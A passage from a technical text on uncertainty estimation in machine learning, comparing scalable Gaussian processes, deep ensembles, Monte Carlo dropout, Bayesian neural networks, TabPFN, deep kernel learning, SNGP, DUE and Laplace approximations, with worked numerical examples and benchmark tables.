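| Up to 100,000 | Any | One graphics processor with 80 GB | Exact Gaussian process, hyperparameters fitted on a subset |
| Up to millions, on a complete grid | Kernel is a product over the grid's directions | One processor | Exact, by Kronecker product |
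| 100,000 to many millions | Smooth function, or class labels | One graphics processor | Inducing points in mini-batches |
| 100,000 to 2 million | Gaussian noise, and narrow error bars would be costly | One graphics processor with 80 GB | Computation-aware Gaussian process |
| 100,000 to a billion | Few inputs, such as place and time; rough function | One graphics processor, or a multi-core machine | Vecchia |
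| 100,000 to millions | One to three inputs, evenly covered, smooth at the grid's spacing | One graphics processor | Grid interpolation |
| 100,000 to 2 million | Dense data with little noise, more than a few inputs | Two or three graphics processors | Iterative solver with sampled error bars |
| 10,000 to 10 million | Dense data, behaviour that differs between regions | One machine at the low end, a supercomputer at the top | Sparse non-stationary kernel |
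| Above 100,000 | Two classes, new inputs like the training data | One ordinary processor | Linear support vector machine on Nyström features, with Platt scaling |

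## Getting uncertainty from a neural network, and how kernel models compare

The approximations in the previous section keep kernel models usable with millions of examples, but most people train neural networks on datasets of that size, and on images and text of any size. Ordinary training doesn't estimate a network's epistemic uncertainty, so the user has to add a method that does. The main methods average over many networks that fit the training data, much as a Gaussian process averages over curves.

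### The softmax probability

A classification network outputs a probability for each class through the softmax function. Training minimises log loss, which is a proper score, so with enough data each probability approaches the true frequency of the class at that input. These probabilities estimate aleatoric uncertainty with no extra computation. A regression network can estimate it too if it outputs a variance alongside its mean. Neither estimate reflects whether the training data included similar inputs.

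Most networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Along a straight line away from the data, each unit eventually stays on or stays off, so the logit changes linearly with distance. Suppose the logit for "enough wind" is 0.5t at a distance t beyond the data. The probability is then 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that almost every ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident if one scales its input up far enough. Temperature scaling with T = 2 only doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence. A support vector machine's score at least settles at a constant far from the data.

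### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random share of the hidden units to zero at each training step, which keeps units from relying too much on one another. Users normally switch it off for prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on. For example, the user might run the same input through the network 30 times with different units missing, then take the average as the prediction and use the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Training takes the same compute as for one network, and prediction takes 30 times as much.

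Gal and Ghahramani justified this by showing that dropout training is a form of variational inference, in which each unit's weights either keep their trained values or are set to zero. But the spread depends largely on the dropout rate. If a unit normally contributes 3 to the output, the standard deviation of that contribution is 1 at a dropout rate of 10% and 3 at a rate of 50%. If training on a million more examples didn't change the weights, the spread wouldn't change either, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data.

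The spread can also be small on unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trains a dropout network on handwritten digits and tests it on pictures of clothing. The network gives some of these pictures very low uncertainty.

### Deep ensembles

Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, usually five, trained from different random starting weights. In regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates the noise, the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and their sum is the total uncertainty.

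Suppose five networks forecast wind speeds of 9.6, 10.1, 9.9, 10.4 and 10.0 metres per second, each with a variance of 1. The variance between the forecasts is 0.07, which brings the total variance to 1.07. If we treat the combined forecast as a bell curve, the chance that the wind speed is at least 8 metres per second is 97%. For an unusual day, the same networks might forecast 6, 14, 9, 12 and 9. The average is still 10, but the total variance is 8.6 and the chance falls to 75%, below the manager's threshold of 80%. If the networks output only means, the total leaves out the noise variance.

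In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because ensembles consistently did better than approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks. The usual explanation is that networks with different starting weights end up in separate valleys of the loss surface, while dropout explores the area around one. They add that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated.

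The members won't necessarily disagree on an unfamiliar input. In the ReLU example, the average probability far from the training data tends to 100% if the logit rises in all five networks, and to 80% if it rises in four and falls in the fifth.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much compute for training and prediction, and five times as much storage, as one network. Methods that reduce these requirements tend to lose the disagreement between members. Snapshot ensembles save several copies of the weights during one training run, but the copies usually lie in the same low-loss region. BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix and gives each member its own small adjustment, and recent work found that its members compute nearly identical functions.

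### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on every weight, conditions on the data, and averages predictions over the posterior. A Gaussian process does the same with functions instead of weights. The network's posterior has no closed form, and with a million weights it has a million dimensions and many separate peaks.

Variational inference approximates the posterior over the weights with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts a mean and a standard deviation per weight, which doubles the number of parameters, and prediction averages over sampled weights. The approximation usually covers a single peak of the posterior, so it understates epistemic uncertainty.

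Markov chain Monte Carlo samples the network's weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Its most accurate version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, needs a pass through the whole training set for every small step, and many steps for a useful sample. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues ran it on modern networks in 2021 and found that it beat deep ensembles on ordinary test data but did surprisingly poorly on data that differed from the training set. Even a well-computed posterior can give poor predictions if the prior or likelihood is wrong, just as a Gaussian process can with the wrong kernel.

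Averaging over weights limits the overconfidence of ReLU networks. If the slope of the logit has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the predicted probability far from the data approaches 84%, the chance that the slope is positive. This is better than the 100% reached without averaging, but still above the manager's threshold. A Gaussian process classifier with a squared-exponential kernel and a prior mean of zero returns to 50% far from the data.

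These are rough costs as multiples of one ordinary network:

| Method | Training | Weights to store | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Variational inference, 30 samples | 2 or more | 2 | 30 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 30 samples | Hundreds or more | 30 | 30 |

### Why a fixed kernel falls behind on images and text

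Shifting a photograph of a cat two pixels to the left changes many of its pixel values. A squared-exponential kernel depends only on the distance between the pixel values of two images, so it can score the shifted copy as less similar to the original than a picture of something else. A neural network learns features in which the original and the shifted copy are close together. Kernel regression does not learn features on its own, as *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) notes.

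A counting argument shows how much this can matter. Suppose the inputs have d = 1,000 coordinates and are spread evenly over a sphere, and the outcome is the product of two coordinates, x₁x₂. A squared-exponential kernel with one length scale is rotation-invariant, meaning that its scores don't change when all the inputs are rotated together. There are about d²/2 = 500,000 independent degree-2 patterns, and the kernel doesn't favor x₁x₂ over the others.

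The kernel's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, one centred on each training example. Such sums span at most n of the 500,000 dimensions, so on average they explain at most n/500,000 of the variance of x₁x₂. With 100,000 examples, at least 80% of the variance is unexplained on average.

Patterns of degree k in d inputs span about dᵏ/k! dimensions, so a rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn one, or about 10⁶ for d = 1,000 and k = 2. Behrooz Ghorbani, Song Mei and colleagues proved sharper versions of this result around 2020. If the number of examples n is well between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, the kernel learns the part of the outcome up to degree k and essentially nothing beyond it.

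A network can do better because x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, so it has to find only two directions in the input space, which take 2,000 numbers to specify. If training finds them, the network needs far fewer examples.

The argument assumes that inputs vary in many directions, but real images vary mostly along a few. With only 20 directions, there would be 210 degree-2 patterns. The argument also assumes a rotation-invariant kernel, which a kernel with a separate length scale for each input is not. Fitting very long length scales to the 998 irrelevant coordinates would reduce the problem to two inputs. This works when whole columns of a table are irrelevant, but no single pixel in a photograph is irrelevant. The outcome must also depend on few directions, because a network has no shortcut for learning a random mixture of all 500,000 patterns. Gradient descent must then find those directions,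 which can be very slow for high-degree patterns.

Kernel models can learn features if we add a mechanism for it. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel model, computes the gradient of its predictions at each training input, and averages the outer products of these gradients into a matrix. It then rescales distances with this matrix and refits the model. For the target function x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0), so after a few rounds the distance should depend almost entirely on the first two coordinates.

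*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports that this method beat the 179 earlier methods in a collection of 121 small classification tasks. The same kernel without feature learning generally had higher error on the larger datasets. A successor, *xRFM* (2025), matched or beat the best tabular methods of its time. These tests measured accuracy, not uncertainty. A Gaussian process that used the rescaled distance would treat the learned matrix as known, so its error bars would leave out uncertainty about the learned features.

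One can also feed a network's features into a kernel. In *Deep kernel learning improves molecular fingerprint prediction from tandem mass spectra*, such a model predicted 5,220 molecular properties better than a support vector machine with a fixed kernel. Its average Matthews correlation (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing) was 0.656, against 0.594 for the support vector machine. On the noisiest data, the figures were 0.511 and 0.415.

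### Infinitely wide networks

There is a direct link between the two kinds of model. Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and draw all its weights at random. The output is a sum of N independent terms, one per unit, divided by √N. By the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows, and so do the outputs at any set of inputs together. An infinitely wide random network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process, as Radford Neal showed in the mid-1990s. For ReLU units, standard normal weights and an angle θ between two inputs, the kernel is

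k(x, x′) = |x| |x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

The kernel value for two inputs of length 1 is 0.5 if they point the same way, 0.16 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues extended this to deep networks in 2018 by applying such a formula layer by layer. The ordinary Gaussian process equations then give exact Bayesian inference for the infinitely wide network, with no weights to train or sample. Papers abbreviate both this kernel and the unrelated nearest-neighbour Gaussian process to NNGP.

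Also in 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that training all the layers of an extremely wide network by gradient descent amounts to kernel regression with another fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Each weight moves so little that the hidden features stay as they were at random initialization. Infinitely wide networks trained this way therefore share the weakness of other fixed kernels. The formula above depends only on lengths and angles, so it is rotation-invariant too.

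Researchers tested these kernels on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues reached 77% accuracy with the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, which processes an image patch by patch. The matching finite network, trained without some standard aids, was about 6 percentage points more accurate. Later that year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached 89% by building more knowledge about images into the kernel. In a large 2020 comparison, Lee and colleagues found that infinite-width kernels were more accurate than finite fully connected networks but less accurate than finite convolutional ones, which fits the feature-learning explanation.

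In 2023 Ben Adlam and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold, to a million images, by adding altered copies, and reached 91.2% accuracy, then a record for a pure kernel method. Finite networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone had reached 96% by 2016. The kernels also take a lot of computing. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so the best kernels must track about a million pairs of pixels in every layer to compare two images, and the original training set has 1.25 billion pairs of images.

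In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed that another way of scaling the weights gives an infinite-width limit in which the features change during training, so the limit is no longer regression with a fixed kernel.

### Where kernel models hold up

With two or three inputs, such as position and time, there are few features to learn. Three inputs have only six degree-2 patterns, and nearby places are already likely to have similar values. This is the main argument for Gaussian processes on spatial data. The gp2Scale tests on topography and temperature compared kernel methods only with one another, so they provide no evidence about neural networks.

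Proteins and small molecules are a harder test because the inputs are long or irregular. Parkinson and Wang (2023), in *Linear-scaling kernels for protein sequences and small molecules outperform deep learning*, built Gaussian processes for them from random features. One of their kernels compares every stretch of nine amino acids in one protein with every such stretch in the other. For two proteins of 250 amino acids, that is 242 × 242 = 58,564 comparisons. With random features, the program adds up the features of all the stretches in each protein and takes the dot product of the two sums, so the work grows in proportion to the protein's length.

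They tested 11 protein tasks and six properties of small molecules. Given only the amino acid sequences, the Gaussian processes beat convolutional networks on eight of the 11 protein tasks and tied on one. Given features from a language model trained on protein sequences, they beat the best fine-tuned language models on six and tied on one. The faster kernel took less than six minutes per task, including hyperparameter tuning. On QM9, a set of 134,000 small molecules, the average error was below 0.2 kilocalories per mole for the three main energy measures. Chemists usually consider an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole good enough.

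Parkinson and Wang also checked calibration. They computed coverage at 100 levels and averaged the gap between stated and observed coverage, so a model whose intervals never contain the truth scores 0.5. On the five tasks with published figures for deep learning methods, the Gaussian processes always scored below 0.15, while the deep methods often scored 0.3 or more. A score of 0.15 is an average gap of 15 percentage points, so even the Gaussian processes could benefit from rescaling. They argue that a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel becomes more uncertain far from the data by construction. This is true of exact Gaussian processes, but theirs uses random features, whose error bars can stay narrow there.

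The deep learning figures came from a benchmark whose final version is *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* by Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025). It ran seven methods on eight tasks, several of which used test proteins unlike those in the training data. Gaussian processes and Bayesian linear regression were often better calibrated than the networks. Ensembles were often among the most accurate networks but also among the worst calibrated, unlike in the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg cite. On the hardest tasks, most methods' uncertainties barely correlated with the actual errors. No method was best throughout. The Gaussian process ran out of memory on the largest of the three protein datasets.

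Better calibration did not always lead to better decisions either. Parkinson and Wang simulated a search of about 150,000 variants of a protein, using a Gaussian process and the upper confidence bound to choose which 864 to measure. The search found the best variant in 30 of 50 runs. In Greenman and colleagues' searches, rules that used the uncertainty almost always beat random choice but never beat testing the variants with the highest predicted values.

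### Networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction

A prior-fitted network learns Bayesian prediction from simulated datasets. The developers write a program that generates random datasets, which serves as the prior. They draw a dataset, hide some of its outcomes, and train a network to predict the hidden outcomes from the rest using log loss, repeating this for millions of datasets. Because log loss is a proper score, the network that outputs the exact Bayesian prediction under that prior has the lowest average loss. The user then gives the trained network a real dataset and the new inputs, and it returns predictive distributions in one pass with no further training.

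If the program drew its datasets from a Gaussian process with the settings from the earlier wind example, an ideal prior-fitted network would return the same forecast for the gauge at half past twelve, 9.82 ± 0.22. If the program also drew the length scale and noise variance at random, the network would average over them, which a Gaussian process can do only approximately.

TabPFN, made by the company Prior Labs, is the best-known prior-fitted network for tables. Its simulators include random neural networks and chains of cause and effect. Like a kernel model, it compares new inputs with stored examples. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the final step for classification is an average of the training labels, with weights that come from a learned measure of similarity between the new row and each training row.

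Its size limits have grown quickly:

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 (2022) | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000, or 100,000 | 200, or 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) states that the model handles both maxima at once. But the documentation page, *Models*, warns that the limits trade off, and the company's hosted service takes at most 200 million cells at a time, enough for a million rows with 200 columns. Businesses need a licence to use the model commercially.

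Above 128,000 rows, TabPFN-3's running time grows with the square of the number of rows, while an exact Gaussian process's grows with the cube. For a million rows, TabPFN-3's stored state takes about 7 gigabytes per ensemble member, compared with 8 terabytes for a kernel matrix.

### How prior-fitted networks compare with Gaussian processes

The most direct comparison is *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which tested TabPFN-2.5 against exact Gaussian processes, both with default settings. It measured uncertainty with the interval score, a proper score for which lower is better. The score is the width of the 95% interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, 40 times its distance from the nearer end of the interval. The table shows median scores over 20 runs, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The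 first five problems have very little noise.

| Problem | Inputs | Examples | Error, Gaussian process | Error, TabPFN | Interval score, Gaussian process | Interval score, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Wing weight | 10 | 100 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| Ackley | 10 | 400 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
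| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Elevators (real data) | 18 | 720 | 0.324 | 0.288 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| Pumadyn (real data) | 32 | 1,280 | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

The Gaussian process does far better when its default squared-exponential kernel suits the function, as on Griewank. On Rosenbrock, TabPFN improves as data are added, but the Gaussian process barely does. Johnson and colleagues let the exponent in the kernel vary rather than fixing it at 2, which greatly improved the Gaussian process on Rosenbrock. Changing TabPFN's settings made no meaningful difference.

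On the buckling problem, the Gaussian process has the smaller error but the worse interval score, because its intervals are much too narrow. Penalties for values outside the intervals make up 1.52 of its score of 1.57. With 160 examples instead of 40, it has both the smaller error and the better interval score.

TabPFN was also faster on the larger problems. On Griewank with 40 inputs and 1,600 examples, it took 4.8 seconds on a GPU and about two minutes on a CPU, while the Gaussian process took 14 minutes.

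TabPFN-3.5 is newer and stronger than the version in that test. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets, with at most about 5,000 training rows each. The seven pretrained tabular models that gave predictive distributions for regression all ranked ahead of the classical methods on CRPS and on every measure of calibration. Their 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes without correction, and conformal prediction added little. XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, had the widest intervals yet covered far too few outcomes. TabPFN-3.5 had the best average rank on CRPS, while a rival, Causilo, was best on calibration.

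Every model had lower coverage in the least favourable region of the inputs, though only slightly lower for the best models. The benchmark drew its training and test rows at random from the same dataset, so it doesn't show how the models perform when conditions change. Prior Labs reports that on data split by time or by group, and on large tables, tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still predicted better than TabPFN-3.5. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the uncorrected prediction sets of such models can cover too much or too little when the predictive distribution is inaccurate.

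Zhao and colleagues did not include a Gaussian process, so the two studies don't show how one with a well-chosen kernel compares with TabPFN-3.5. On a table with a thousand rows, both models run in seconds or minutes, so it makes sense to try both and compare their scores on held-out data.

A Gaussian process also separates the noise variance from its uncertainty about the function, while TabPFN returns one distribution that contains both. One distribution is enough to decide whether to sell, but not whether to pay for another reading.

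## Putting a Gaussian process on top of a neural network

A neural network learns its own features but gives no epistemic error bar. A Gaussian process gives one but needs a good measure of similarity between inputs, which the learned features can provide. In the combined model, the network turns an input x into a list of features h(x), and the Gaussian process takes h(x) as its input instead of x. Usually h(x) is the list of numbers that enters the network's last layer. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, h(x) has 2,048 entries.

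### What the extra layer costs

ImageNet, the usual training set for ResNet50, has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. An exact Gaussian process on their features would need a kernel matrix of 13 terabytes. The practical methods therefore use m random features or m inducing points, the approximations described earlier for large datasets. With random features φ(x), the Gaussian process becomes a linear model with m weights, and the variance of a prediction depends on one table, the covariance S of those weights. For a regression with noise variance σ² and a prior variance of 1 for each weight,

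S⁻¹ = I + [φ(x₁)φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ] / σ²

variance(x) = φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)

S is an m by m matrix, regardless of the number of training examples. With m = 1,024, it has about a million entries, which take up 4 MB in single precision. Each training example adds one term to the sum, so a program can build S⁻¹ in a single pass over the data, batch by batch, without storing the features.

In that pass, adding each image to the sum takes about a million multiplications, while computing its features with ResNet50 takes about four billion. Inverting the finished matrix takes about as much computation as processing one image. At prediction time, computing the variance takes another million multiplications, or 0.03% of the network's computation. A deep ensemble of five networks multiplies the total computation by five.

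### Training the features and the kernel together

Deep kernel learning, which Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats the network's weights as hyperparameters of the kernel k(h(x), h(x′)). It fits the weights and the kernel's other hyperparameters together by maximising the marginal likelihood, using the chain rule to backpropagate gradients from the kernel matrix through the network.

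With two or three hyperparameters, the marginal likelihood guards fairly well against overfitting. With millions of weights it does not, for a reason that takes a few lines of algebra. Write K + σ²I = sA, where s scales the signal and noise variances together and A depends on the features. The log marginal likelihood is then, up to a constant,

−yᵀA⁻¹y / 2s − ½ log det(sA)

The best value of s is yᵀA⁻¹y/n, which makes the first term equal to −n/2 whatever the features are. Any further improvement has to come from a smaller determinant. The determinant gets smaller when the training examples are more strongly correlated, so training pushes the network to give many of them nearly the same features.

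Suppose a coin toss decides whether the wind is 1 metre per second above or below its usual speed on each of four days, so there is no pattern to learn. The differences from the usual speed are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A kernel that treats the days as unrelated, with a total variance of 1, has a log marginal likelihood of −5.7. A flexible network can give the first two days one feature value and the last two a distant one. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the log marginal likelihood rises to −0.8. Reducing the noise variance to 0.0001 raises it to 3.8, and it keeps rising as the noise variance shrinks further.

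If the network then places a fifth day with the first two, the model with a noise variance of 0.01 forecasts 1.00 ± 0.07, even though a coin toss decides the outcome.

Sebastian Ober, Carl Rasmussen and Mark van der Wilk demonstrated the problem in 2021. On a small one-dimensional dataset and on standard regression datasets, deep kernels trained on all the training data at every step fitted that data far better than the test data. In some cases they overfitted more than an ordinary neural network without a Bayesian layer. Training on small random batches reduced the overfitting, and so did averaging over the network's weights instead of choosing one best set.

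### Feature collapse

The Gaussian process measures distance between the network's features, so the quality of its error bar depends on those features. Suppose a network predicts from air pressure and humidity whether there will be enough wind, and only pressure matters in the training data. The network can then learn features that depend on pressure alone. An hour with ordinary pressure and a humidity far outside the training range gets the same features as many training hours, so its kernel scores with them are close to 1 and its variance is close to zero. This variance is too small, because the training data contain no evidence about wind at such a humidity.

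Feature collapse occurs when a neural network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. In 2021, Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that, without constraints, the deep kernel learning objective pushes distant inputs towards the features of the training examples.

The usual remedy is spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. During training, the program estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a limit c, scales the matrix down so that its norm equals c. If the limit is 6, for example, a matrix with norm 12 has all its entries halved.

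The limit preserves distances in networks made of residual blocks, which output their input x plus a correction g(x). If the correction changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1, the distance between the block's outputs is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance between its inputs. The added x prevents the collapse because the correction changes too little to cancel the difference between the inputs. In the example, information about humidity would still reach the last layer.

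The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors multiply. Over 16 blocks with α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 0.19 times their original size or grow to 4.6 times. With α = 0.5, these factors are 0.000015 and 657. Practical settings go beyond the theorem's range. In *probly*, a benchmark of uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) set the limit on the spectral norm to 6, where the theorem gives no lower bound on the distance.

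Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, explain why a strict limit is undesirable. Networks compress their inputs, so they cannot preserve every distance, and a tight limit hurts accuracy by making each block nearly copy its input. Liu and colleagues tune the limit on validation data.

### SNGP

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2020, is the best-known last-layer Gaussian process. It changes an ordinary classifier as follows.

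1. Cap the spectral norm of the weight matrices in the residual blocks.
2. Replace the last layer with random features of h(x), φ(x) = √(2s²/m) cos(Wh(x) + b), followed by one list of trainable weights β for each class. The program draws W and b once at random and never changes them. Here s² is the signal variance.
3. Train everything with the usual log loss and a penalty on the size of β.
4. In the last pass over the data, build the covariance of β with Laplace's method. For two classes, S⁻¹ = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i and λ sets the strength of the prior.
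5. For a new input, compute the logit φ(x)·β and its variance φ(x)ᵀSφ(x).

Because this layer uses random features, its error bars can be too narrow far from the data. If λ = 1, s² = 1, and the 1.28 million ImageNet examples were spread evenly over 1,024 features with an average p(1 − p) of 0.1, each direction would gain a precision of 125, and the variance would be under 1% of its prior value for every input. If the network fits its training set so well that p(1 − p) averages 0.001, the variance would be 44% of the prior value, again for every input. Real features are spread unevenly, so an unfamiliar image gets a larger variance than others only if its features point in directions that were rare in the training images.

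The overall size of the variance therefore depends on how closely the network fits its training data. Liu and colleagues set s² by minimising log loss on a small held-out set, which also avoids the overfitting that comes with maximising the marginal likelihood.

The final step turns the logit and its variance into a probability. SNGP can draw random logits and average their softmax outputs, or use a shortcut called the mean-field approximation:

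p = softmax( logits / √(1 + (π/8) × variance) )

With two classes, a logit of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 5, the square root in the formula is 3.29. Dividing by it shrinks the logit to 0.49 and lowers the probability from 83% to 62%. This matches the full average for the same numbers in the comparison with support vector machines. The formula amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, so it never changes the predicted class.

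Liu and colleagues tested the idea on small two-dimensional problems with 500 training points per class. A 12-layer network with a Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalisation was overconfident far from the data. Adding spectral normalisation made its uncertainty look much like that of an exact Gaussian process. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes.

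On real images, spectral normalisation mattered less than the Gaussian process layer. Liu and colleagues ran each model with and without it:

| Test | Measure | Plain network | Gaussian process layer only | With spectral normalisation (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against photos of house numbers | AUROC | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 against photos of house numbers | AUROC | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
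| ImageNet | Calibration error | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Requests to a chatbot, some outside its services | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Requests to a chatbot, some outside its services | Calibration error | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.014 |

In the two CIFAR tests, the difference between the last two columns is smaller than the random variation between training runs. On ImageNet it is larger than that variation, but the Gaussian process layer accounts for most of the improvement over the plain network. Spectral normalisation helped most on the language task.

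### DUE

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE; van Amersfoort et al., 2021) also combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process layer. It uses inducing points in the feature space instead of random features and trains them jointly with the network on the variational lower bound. DUE is therefore deep kernel learning with a constraint against feature collapse. Like other inducing-point models, it can train on small batches, the setting in which Ober and colleagues saw less overfitting.

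In a one-dimensional comparison by Liu and colleagues, an inducing-point model's predictions did not return to the prior mean away from the data, but depended on where the inducing points were. A random-feature model's predictions did return to the prior mean, apart from small ripples. Liu and colleagues add that newer inducing-point methods may avoid the problem.

DUE is harder to scale to many classes than SNGP. Standard DUE has a separate m-by-m covariance for each class, so the covariances for 1,000 classes with m = 1,024 take 4 GB. SNGP implementations commonly share one covariance across all classes.

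### Laplace approximations after training

SNGP and DUE require changes to the network, whereas a Laplace approximation adds the variance after training and leaves the trained network as it is. It applies Laplace's method, described earlier for Gaussian process classifiers, taking the trained weights as the peak of the posterior.

The last-layer version does this only for the final layer's weights. The features h(x) replace φ(x), so the model is a Gaussian process with the kernel h(x)·h(x′). ResNet50's last layer has about two million weights, and their full covariance would take 17 TB. Software therefore usually approximates it by a product of a 2,048-by-2,048 table for the features and a 1,000-by-1,000 table for the classes, which together take 21 MB.

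With this kernel, the variance grows with the length of h(x) instead of returning to a fixed prior value. In a ReLU network, it therefore keeps growing along a line away from the data, and so does the logit. With the slope from the earlier ReLU example (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5), the probability levels off at 83% under the mean-field formula, close to the 84% from the full average. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 result by Agustinus Kristiadi and colleagues that even this minimal treatment measurably reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks. However, an unfamiliar image that activates few features has a short h(x) and so gets a small variance.

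Linearised Laplace covers all the weights. It replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around the trained weights,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

where ŵ stands for the trained weights and J(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. A model that is linear in Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process, and with equal prior variances its kernel is proportional to J(x)·J(x′). This is the neural tangent kernel of the trained network. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, so software approximates the covariance layer by layer. Bayesian LoRA applies the same idea to the small matrices that people add to a large language model to fine-tune it.

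### Kernels made from the features alone

Deep kernel learning feeds the network's features into a standard kernel, which still needs an approximation when n is large. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (Stephenson, 2026) drops the standard kernel and uses the network's p outputs directly, with k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The kernel matrix then has rank at most p, so the exact posterior needs only a p-by-p matrix, built in batches like S.

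Stephenson fits the network on subsets of the training data and then rescales the variances with the method of Allison and colleagues. On standard tabular datasets, the model matched the accuracy of Allison and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method, beat inducing points and made predictions faster than both. The kernel tends to be too smooth, so Stephenson multiplies two such kernels, which gives p₁ × p₂ features. Two networks with 50 outputs each then behave like one with 2,500, but the matrix to invert has 50 times as many rows and columns as it would with a single 50-output network.

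The paper also proves that, under smoothness assumptions on the true function, the posterior concentrates around it as data accumulate. This result applies to inputs like the training data. Away from them, the kernel has the same problem as other models with far fewer features than examples. With a million readings spread evenly over 1,000 features and a noise variance of 0.1, the model's variance is about a ten-thousandth of its prior value everywhere, so nearly all of the predictive uncertainty comes from the noise term.

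Deep basis kernels, a recent design, also build the kernel from a small set of functions that a neural network learns. They include deep kernel learning with inducing points and Gaussian last layers as special cases. Maximising the marginal likelihood can make the learned functions redundant, as in the coin-toss example, where the kernel matrix for four readings had rank 2. The training objective proposed for deep basis kernels instead scores the model's predictions directly on small batches and adds a separate complexity penalty.

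### From uncertain logits to probabilities

SNGP and the Laplace methods all produce a Gaussian distribution over the logits. The average of the softmax over that distribution has no exact formula, and estimating it by sampling adds work to each prediction. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) reports about 7% extra time for 1,000 samples on a ResNet50 and more on smaller networks.

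One proposal replaces the softmax with a separate logistic curve for each class. The mean-field adjustment accounts for the variance of each logit, and dividing the results by their sum gives the probabilities. Suppose the logits for usable, calm and stormy wind have means of 2, −1 and −3 and variances of 4, 1 and 1. The adjusted logistic values are 0.777, 0.300 and 0.073, which give probabilities of 68%, 26% and 6%. Ignoring the variances would give 74%, 22% and 4%. If a cumulative normal curve replaces the logistic one, the average for each class is exact, and only the division by the sum is approximate.

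Mucsányi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet for each combination of method and output function. For last-layer Laplace with logistic curves, the formula gave a calibration error of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 samples from the same model. With normal curves, the two errors were equal to within the noise. The new outputs were also better calibrated than the softmax with SNGP and with a network that predicts the variance of its logits directly.

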